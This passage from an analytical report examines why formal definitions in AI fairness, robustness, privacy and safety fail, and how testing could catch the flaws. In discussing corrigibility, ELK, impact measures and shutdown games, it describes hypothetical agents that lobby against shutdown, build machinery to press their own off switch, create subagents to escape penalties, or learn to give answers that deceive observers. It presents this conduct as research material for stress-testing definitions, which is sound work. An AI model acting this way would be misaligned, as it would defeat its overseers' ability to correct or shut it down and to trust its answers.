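Even the definition of robustness was adopted most deeply after it had been criticised. RobustBench opened in 2020, a year after Jacobsen and colleagues had shown that people read many of the altered digits differently. RobustBench used a much smaller ε for photographs than Jacobsen's experiment had used for digits, so its organisers could reasonably have thought that the problem didn't apply. Bartoldson and colleagues found the problem in photographs only in 2024. A few per cent of pictures with bad labels had made little difference to the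 ranking while classifiers were failing on most pictures.

Other flaws appear late because the meaning of the defined word changes. In safety engineering, a safe system is usually one without unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safe" has spread in AI to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes a similar change. An influential 2016 agenda for AI safety dealt with accidents and treated protection from attackers as a separate field, while the 2025 International AI Safety Report includes malicious use.

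A test can become wrong without anyone changing it. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary shift. A fixed set of examples slowly stops matching what people mean by the term, and nobody could have found that flaw when the test was published.

People disagree about how far "AI safety" has widened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think in *What Is AI Safety?* that it should cover every harm from AI, but find that researchers often treat bias and privacy as marginal to it. For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) had language models classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

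Part of that gap comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions. The models had to put each paper in exactly one class, and the definition of safety covered misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, so a paper mainly about discrimination counted as ethics. They acknowledge this and call the definitions their main design decision.

### What makes a formula attractive

The three definitions that reached software or benchmarks are the ones a computer can check most easily. Selection rates and error rates need only a file of decisions, groups and outcomes, and robust accuracy needs only labelled pictures and an attack program. The other five need a causal model, a utility function or an idealised agent, and have stayed mostly in research papers. Ease of checking predicts adoption much better than the seriousness of the flaws does.

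Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give a similar explanation for the appeal of measures that compare groups. These measures are numerical, and a computer scientist can calculate them without studying the society around the system. Easily calculated measures also appeal to people outside fairness research. Some American health programmes want to enrol the patients who would benefit most from extra care. That benefit is hard to measure, so their software instead predicts which patients will cost the most. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same predicted costs.

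Reviewers also reward formulas. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) recall that an experienced colleague told Lipton, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewing works without endorsing it. Lipton and Steinhardt also suspect that rapid growth left the field short of experienced reviewers, who are most likely to notice a badly chosen term or an irrelevant theorem.

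Ease of computation is still only a partial explanation. The comparison is small, with three cases against five, and the law had created a demand for fairness measures before any toolkit existed. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, but that figure does not show how many of those metrics are flawed.

### How caveats disappear

Watkins and colleagues trace how small edits, such as replacing "evidence of" with "defines", turned the 1978 Guidelines into the 2014 formula. Together the edits remove the agency, the job and the exceptions, though most of them look like ordinary tidying to make the formula general.

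Lipton and Steinhardt describe the same thing happening to an explanation. A well-known paper on training neural networks proposed that its method worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", a term it never defined precisely. A later paper called it "well-known" that this shift makes networks hard to train, although other work suggests the explanation may be wrong.

These examples show that caveats can disappear, but not how often. Lipton and Steinhardt picked cases, some from their own papers, to illustrate a problem, and didn't count how many citations were accurate. Among the cases in the table, Clark kept the conditions of the off-switch theorem in an abstract, while others dropped them or moved the objections to a footnote.

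A suggestive name makes the loss easier. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that fairness research now uses words like "opportunity" and "discrimination" for simple statistics, which can mislead policymakers about how easy fairness is to achieve. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people may adopt a system labelled "fair" without examining it, because they take the label as a guarantee. Selbst and colleagues use "closure by redefinition", a term from the sociology of technology, for cases where people change the problem to fit an existing solution. Microsoft's Fairlearn avoided some of this by calling its measure the "selection rate ratio", which doesn't imply legal compliance.

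### What software and separate communities explain

Selbst and colleagues write that "code calcifies". Programmers learn to write code that others can reuse anywhere, so a definition of fairness becomes a module that works equally well on loans and prison sentences. Once the definition is in a package, the next user inherits it without having to choose it. By February 2022 people had downloaded the toolkits in Watkins and colleagues' survey more than 600,000 times, though downloads don't show how many people used the 80% threshold.

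Benchmarks can be harder to correct than ordinary software. Li and colleagues point out that software libraries have version numbers and notices about outdated features, while benchmark developers have no settled way to tell users that a benchmark is no longer valid. They interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, some of whom didn't know whether anyone was using their work. One had put a benchmark on a public site, presented it at a conference and heard little afterward.

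The same interviews suggest a limit to the damage, because flawed public benchmarks may influence research papers more than products. Developers in industry said their companies based safety decisions on internal tests, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks, though five people are too few to represent an industry. Companies' internal definitions may be no better, and outsiders can't check them. Public definitions aren't reliably good either. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured, or none.

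The lack of collaboration between AI safety and ethics researchers also may not explain why adoption did not wait, because researchers can read work by people they never write with. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

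Separation between research communities clearly mattered for machine learning and educational testing, whose work was about forty years apart. Most of the other cases don't need this explanation. Armstrong criticised Turner's measure in the online community where Turner had proposed it, Goodfellow helped write the main critique of the norm ball, and Friedler and Venkatasubramanian criticised the use of their own formula.

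### When a flawed definition is worth using

Sometimes people adopt a flawed definition because the alternative is worse. This can be true when an agency with few staff uses the four-fifths rule, or when a small norm ball serves as a first test. Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously a similar objection to their own advice, which is that a landmark 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. The experiments were so expensive, and the results so important, that waiting for separate tests might have done the field more harm than good.

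This is a good defence of using a rough measure as long as everyone remembers that it is rough. It doesn't justify applying a hiring threshold to medical spending, or choosing an ε so large that the right answer counts as a mistake. Jacobs and Wallach realistically accept that people will need to measure contested ideas like fairness, and ask them to state which understanding they are measuring. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe and ProPublica could then have argued openly about whether having a score mean the same thing for each group matters more than having equal error rates.

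### Eight failures and a definition that lasted

All eight definitions have known flaws, which makes them useful case studies but means they can't show how often definitions fail. The table could look the same whether researchers had proposed 20 formal definitions in these years or 2,000. People also look hardest for flaws in definitions that others use, so an obscure definition may have no known counterexample only because nobody has tried to find one.

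Differential privacy is a widely used definition that has held up better. Cynthia Dwork, who later led the 2011 paper on fairness, introduced it in 2006 with Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. Let M be a procedure that publishes results from a dataset, with some randomness. It is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

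P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means that one person's record hardly changes what the procedure is likely to publish. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have evaded tax. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader then says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" is weak evidence that someone evaded tax, but if 40% of people say "yes", the researchers can solve 0.25 + 0.5p = 0.4, where p is the share of evaders, and estimate that 30% evaded tax.

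In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork showed in 2006 that a useful database can't meet this definition. Someone who knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height from the published average, even if she isn't in the data. Differential privacy guarantees only that her own record makes little difference to the published results. This guarantee holds against every attacker, whatever they already know, and it weakens predictably with repeated use, because the values of ε add up.

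The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify how large ε may be, a weakness it shares with the norm ball. The US Census Bureau announced an ε of about 17 for the data on people in its 2020 redistricting files, and e^17 is about 24 million. That is a worst-case limit, and the real loss of privacy may be far smaller, but the inequality alone guarantees little at that level. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala showed that hiding one record may not hide a person whose data are closely related to other people's. If a disease spreads through a whole household, for example, the other members' records can reveal that the person whose record is hidden probably had it too.

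In 2012 Ilya Mironov found that standard implementations of differential privacy could leak the exact values they were meant to hide, because computers round the random noise in recognisable ways. His fix changed how the software rounds its results but kept the definition the same.

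## Which tests would have found the flaws earlier

Researchers could have found most of the flaws in the eight definitions by working through them by hand, running a small simulation or spending a few days on library research. The table lists seven ways to test a definition and the cases where each would have helped. The costs are rough estimates, except the last, which is the amount one contest paid out.

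| Test | Where it would have helped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Try extreme and trivial cases | Four-fifths rule, robustness, off-switch game, impact measures | Hours |
| Check that the conditions can hold together | Group fairness, corrigibility | Days |
| Go from two options, agents or time steps to three | Harm, impact measures, off-switch game | Days |
| Let an optimiser maximise the definition in a toy world | Counterfactual fairness, robustness, corrigibility, impact measures | Weeks |
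| Search older literatures | Group fairness, robustness, harm | Days to weeks |
| Share test cases | Impact measures, harm | Months to build, hours to use |
| Pay people to find counterexamples | Corrigibility, impact measures | $274,000 |

Researchers could have run all seven tests when the definitions came out, although in 2014 nobody had yet built a shared set of cases suitable for testing corrigibility.

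*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 papers that look for "fairness bugs", which are mismatches between how software behaves and the fairness conditions its developers chose. A college that chose counterfactual fairness and ended up admitting students by lottery would have no bug in this sense. Testing the definition itself requires comparing its results with what people think is fair.

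### Extreme and trivial cases

The quickest test is to set each quantity in a definition to its smallest and largest values, and to try systems that do nothing or always give the same answer. For the norm ball, this takes one line of arithmetic. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any picture plain grey. With a max-norm ε of 0.5, the ball around every handwritten 3 and every handwritten 7 contains that grey picture, and a robust classifier would have to label it both 3 and 7. Anyone who set ε at 0.4 therefore had good reason to check whether people could still read the digits. Researchers could have done this calculation in 2014, five years before Jacobsen and colleagues ran their experiment.

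When selection rates are close to 100%, an employer can reject one group four times as often as another and still satisfy the four-fifths rule. Rohin Shah challenged Turner's list of requirements for impact measures with a trivial case, a penalty so high that the agent never does anything. Some people checked extreme cases in their own work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out what a robot does when it is certain that an action is good, and the 1978 Guidelines include an exception for small numbers.

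Some flaws appear only at intermediate settings. Holtman's factory agent lobbied only when each attempt caused a moderate delay, so a tester who tried just very short and very long delays would have missed the flaw.

### Conditions that have to hold together

If a definition has several conditions, or must hold alongside another definition, we can look for the smallest example that meets all the requirements. Suppose one group has two people and another has four, with one reoffender in each. If we count only how many reoffenders and non-reoffenders in each group get a high-risk label, there are 32 possible results. Only four give the groups equal false positive and false negative rates.

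| Who gets the high-risk label | PPV in the group of two | PPV in the group of four |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Undefined | Undefined |
| Everybody | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only the reoffenders | 1 | 1 |
| Only the non-reoffenders | 0 | 0 |

The PPV also matches only if the tool is always right or always wrong. (Chouldechova's formula divides by the PPV, so it leaves out the tool that is always wrong.) In groups this small, the error rates can take only a few values, so the search suggests a conflict without proving one for larger groups. But it would show a researcher what to try to prove, and the proof is a few lines of algebra.

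Darlington ran this compatibility test with correlations in 1971. Kleinberg and colleagues did so again 45 years later, as did Chouldechova. Soares and colleagues applied it to corrigibility when they noticed that their conditions on successors and on normal work conflict. It has the best record of the seven tests because it found the conflict each time somebody tried it. It can show that conditions are compatible, but not that they are good.

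### From two to three

Comparing only a new treatment with an old one could not have revealed the problem that Sawant and Stensrud found with three treatments, because two treatments can't form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Doctors who switch treatments whenever the new one helps more patients than it harms are in effect holding a majority vote among their patients, so anyone who knew Condorcet's example could have predicted the cycle.

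Adding a second robot to the test reveals a flaw in attainable utility preservation, because the second robot can do what the penalty discourages the first from doing. Adding a time step shows that the simple stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. In the off-switch game, Garber and colleagues needed three versions of the operating system, instead of two, to show that giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less.

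It is hard to know how many agents to test, because a definition that works with three may fail with four. The number of cases also grows quickly with each added agent. If each robot has five possible moves, two robots have 25 combinations at each step and four have 625.

### Letting a computer maximise the definition

An optimiser can find flaws that nobody has thought of. The tester writes the definition as a score for the optimiser to maximise, and keeps a separate, hidden score for what people want. Any plan that does well on the definition and badly on the hidden score is a candidate counterexample. In the coin example for utility indifference, a program that tried both plans would have chosen to build the arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

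This is roughly how Holtman found the lobbying and how Krakovna and colleagues found agents that put a rescued vase back on the belt. Nilforoshan and colleagues used it to test causal fairness definitions on simulated college applicants. All of them needed only ordinary computers.

Robustness researchers had plenty of optimisers, but they used them to search each norm ball for a picture that changed the classifier's answer, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues looked for pictures that changed people's answers. A program can check a classifier's answer at almost no cost, but checking people's answers requires recruiting people, which probably explains some of the delay.

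An optimiser can exploit only what its test environment contains. Krakovna and colleagues used grids with one robot each, so training on them, however long, would not have revealed Armstrong's subagent problem.

### Older literatures and shared cases

A literature search has to start from the ordinary word, such as "fairness", because another field will have used different technical terms. Darlington's 1971 paper was about "cultural fairness". A search for "equalized odds" would not have found Petersen and Novick, who rejected that condition 40 years before it got that name.

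An early warning about the norm ball came in 2004, when Zhou Wang and colleagues, who studied image quality, published several distorted copies of a photograph, all at the same ℓ2 distance from the original. Some looked almost perfect and others badly damaged. Their point was about the distance, not classifiers, so a robustness researcher would have had to make the connection.

The two groups that formalised harm in 2022 have the best record here. They tested their formulas on the philosophers' puzzles, which served as a shared set of test cases, although nobody had designed them for that purpose.

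Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind designed such a set for agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Its eight small worlds test, among other things, whether an agent causes side effects and how it responds to an off switch. The agent sees a reward in each world, and in most of them a hidden score records whether it behaved as its designers wanted. The set predates the impact measures of 2018 and includes the box that an agent can push into a corner. That example showed that the unreachability measure fails to distinguish between two irreversible changes.

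Shared cases make definitions comparable, but they also let researchers tailor definitions to those cases. Both definitions of harm can handle the Batman case with a suitable choice of default or of facts to hold fixed, but this is little evidence that they can handle cases the philosophers never considered. A good set would need new cases regularly, preferably from people who had not written any of the definitions.

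### Paying for counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) alternates between proposing methods and looking for cases where they would fail. Its main problem in 2022 was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI model to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer. One researcher proposes a training method, and another describes a possible world in which a model trained that way would give false answers even though it knew the true ones. The researchers then revise the method to handle that world and look for another in which it would fail.

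Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and thieves replace the camera's picture with a fake showing the jewels still in their case. We want the model to report that the jewels are gone, but it might have learned to give whatever answer a person watching the video would give. Both kinds of model give the same answers on training examples where people can see what happened, so rewarding correct answers on those examples doesn't favour the honest one.

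ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had published, even if a new counterexample could defeat it. ARC also described a general strategy for finding counterexamples, "get what you train for", which is to assume that the model does whatever gives it the best training score and then look for a world where that is bad.

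The same attack works on utility indifference. In the building-site example, the agent gets the highest corrected utility by choosing the unstoppable machinery. Soares and colleagues found this themselves, and commenters on Turner's 2018 post attacked impact measures in a similar way without pay.

The contest attracted 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 entrants $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal, not counting the time its staff spent reading and replying. Several entries contained counterexamples or tricks that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the entries were more alike than it had expected. Doubling the number of entrants may therefore produce less than twice as many new ideas, at least if they have all read the same report.

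ARC required each proposal to be precise enough for someone to implement, unless the entrant also supplied a counterexample to it. The same rule would be useful for any definition, because nobody can effectively challenge one that its proponents can reinterpret whenever a counterexample appears.

### How cryptographers specify the attacker

A security definition in cryptography states what the attacker can do. The modern approach to encryption goes back to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982, and its standard form is a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encrypted copy of one of them and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

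P(correct guess) ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount

In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can encrypt any messages they like before guessing what a given ciphertext contains. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, they can also have ciphertexts decrypted. In 1990, Moni Naor and Moti Yung allowed decryption only before the attacker received the ciphertext to guess. In 1991, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon also allowed it afterwards, for any ciphertext except that one.

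Elgamal encryption, for example, turns a message m into a pair of numbers (u, v), where v is m multiplied by a secret number that only the owner of the key can work out from u. Under a standard assumption, the scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks. But an attacker who can get other pairs decrypted can recover m by submitting (u, 4v), receiving 4m and dividing by 4.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that this worry was practical, even though few people will decrypt messages for a stranger. Some web servers revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format, which was enough for an attacker to recover the secret that protected a connection by sending roughly a million well-chosen messages. The stronger definition was seven years old by then, so software in cryptography also lagged behind what cryptographers knew.

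Definitions in AI safety could specify an agent's powers in the same way. Researchers might claim that an impact measure limits an agent that can move objects, one that can also build subagents, or one that can also persuade people. Armstrong's second robot would then have counted as a failure at a stated level of power, and users of the measure could check which level they needed.

The comparison with cryptography has limits. Koblitz and Menezes found that even good security definitions leave out real attacks. In the encryption game, everyone also agrees on who won, because the guess is either right or wrong. But people who disagree about whether withholding a tip harms a waiter would also disagree about whether an attacker had broken a definition of harm.

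### What a machine-checked proof adds

A proof checker such as Lean rejects any argument with a missing step, a safeguard cryptographers have needed. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a way to prepare messages for encryption, and many people believed their proof showed it was secure against the strongest chosen-ciphertext attack. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that this argument had a gap. The same year, other researchers used a different proof to show that the method is secure when combined with RSA, the encryption system it was mostly used with.

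A checker would also have caught some of the errors in this report's cases. It would have rejected Nayebi's proof for agents with high discount factors and the mathematical property that Halpern and Pearl wrongly claimed for their 2005 definition of causation.

Proof checkers also expose hidden assumptions, because every assumption has to appear in the statement. Someone formalising the off-switch theorem would have to write down that the person is rational and that the robot's beliefs are right. They could then delete each assumption in turn and see whether the proof still worked. Contradictory assumptions imply anything, even that 0 = 1, so they could also test whether a definition's conditions are compatible by trying to prove 0 = 1 from them. If Lean accepts the proof, nothing can satisfy all the conditions.

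None of this helps when the concept is wrong. Lean would accept Turner's theorem about attainable goals, which is true but applies equally to harmless actions. The proof for the certified digit classifier was also correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep labels people no longer agreed with.

### What AI can and can't test

AI systems have become very good at finding counterexamples to exact statements. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map from n numbers to n numbers has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant, which makes it reversible near every point, then it is reversible everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the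 map in three lines. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed.

Checking this counterexample takes minutes, but finding it by brute force would have been nearly hopeless. As Tao explains, roughly 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The three polynomials together have 360. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle, and checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. The case also supports going from two to three, since the conjecture is easy to prove for one variable, open for two and false for three.

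Several tests of definitions are exact problems of the same form, such as "find three treatments where each helps more patients than it harms compared with the last" and "find a world where this penalty is zero and the vase breaks". A current model could probably have found the tuberculosis cycle very quickly if asked. People would still have to pose the problem and decide whether the result counts against the definition.

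Models are much less reliable at judgements of that kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs where an experienced researcher had a strong preference. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 of 20 attempts, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Swapping the order of the proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

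The human figure for comparison is 77% agreement between researchers, but people did not find the task easy either. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals in pairs. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 68% by having them talk through their disagreements and keeping only judgements made with strong confidence, and to 77% by also requiring a clear gap in the scores. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The proposals were for experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging definitions.

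Models do far better when a task has a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. This suggests that a model could run the toy-world tests well if a person wrote the hidden score.

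Writing that score is the hard part. An agent that tests a thousand definitions against a bad one will pass many that should fail. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a set of 1,099 real research proposals to test models' judgement, warn that AI research agents without a reliable early filter may scale up flawed methods.

### Counterexamples that prove too much

Some counterexamples would defeat any definition. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, an online essay, imagines a supposedly low-impact AI with four possible outputs. Three each turn on a coloured light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the designers can't remember which. Everyone would call the war the high-impact choice. But if a utility function depends only on keeping yellow lights out of one room for one hour, the war is harmless and the yellow light is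 a disaster. The essay concludes that no measure can be low-impact for every possible utility function, so someone has to specify which changes matter, and it extends the argument to corrigibility.

A commenter compared this to a "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method works on every conceivable problem. Programmers routinely get decent results despite such theorems because the cases they encounter are not arbitrary, and an AI with sensible concepts would presumably never consider the yellow-light function. The essay's author replied that a formal counterexample was fair because people had presented their definitions formally, and that ruling out silly utility functions requires saying which ones are reasonable.

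The author is right about any measure claimed to cover every utility function, and Turner's 2018 list of goals came close to that, but the commenter is right that the example is little evidence about a measure for a particular robot in a particular house. A useful check is whether a counterexample also defeats the alternatives. The tuberculosis cycle defeats rules that count patients but not rules that weigh the size of each harm, so it helps us choose between them. Smola and Smola's theorem defeats every finite list of group fairness criteria, so it gives no reason to prefer one list to another.

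ARC looks for any world where a training method fails, and acknowledges that such situations may or may not come up in practice. Requiring a method to work in every such world is sensible for a system that might be much more capable than its designers, but very demanding for hiring software.

### What early testing could destroy

Using these tests to screen papers would take time and could also block useful work. If reviewers had rejected every definition with a known counterexample, utility indifference would never have been published, because the paper that proposed it also described its flaws. Causal indifference, which removes the two worst flaws, might not have followed. Researchers also learned how to expose weak defences by working with the norm ball, even though it was a poor definition of robustness.

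It makes sense to test a definition more thoroughly as more people depend on it. For a paper, a few hours of testing extreme cases is reasonable and would rarely stop anyone publishing. A public benchmark, or a software package with hundreds of thousands of downloads, can justify weeks of simulation and a search of other fields. By that standard, the researchers who proposed the eight definitions mostly tested them enough, but the people who put three of them into software and benchmarks did too little testing.

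Cryptographers still use the weaker definition of secure encryption, which requires resistance only to chosen-plaintext attacks. ML-KEM, a US standard designed to protect keys from quantum computers, starts with a scheme meant to meet only that definition and uses a general method to turn it into one that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. Designers can safely build on the weaker scheme because it is labeled with the attack it is supposed to resist.
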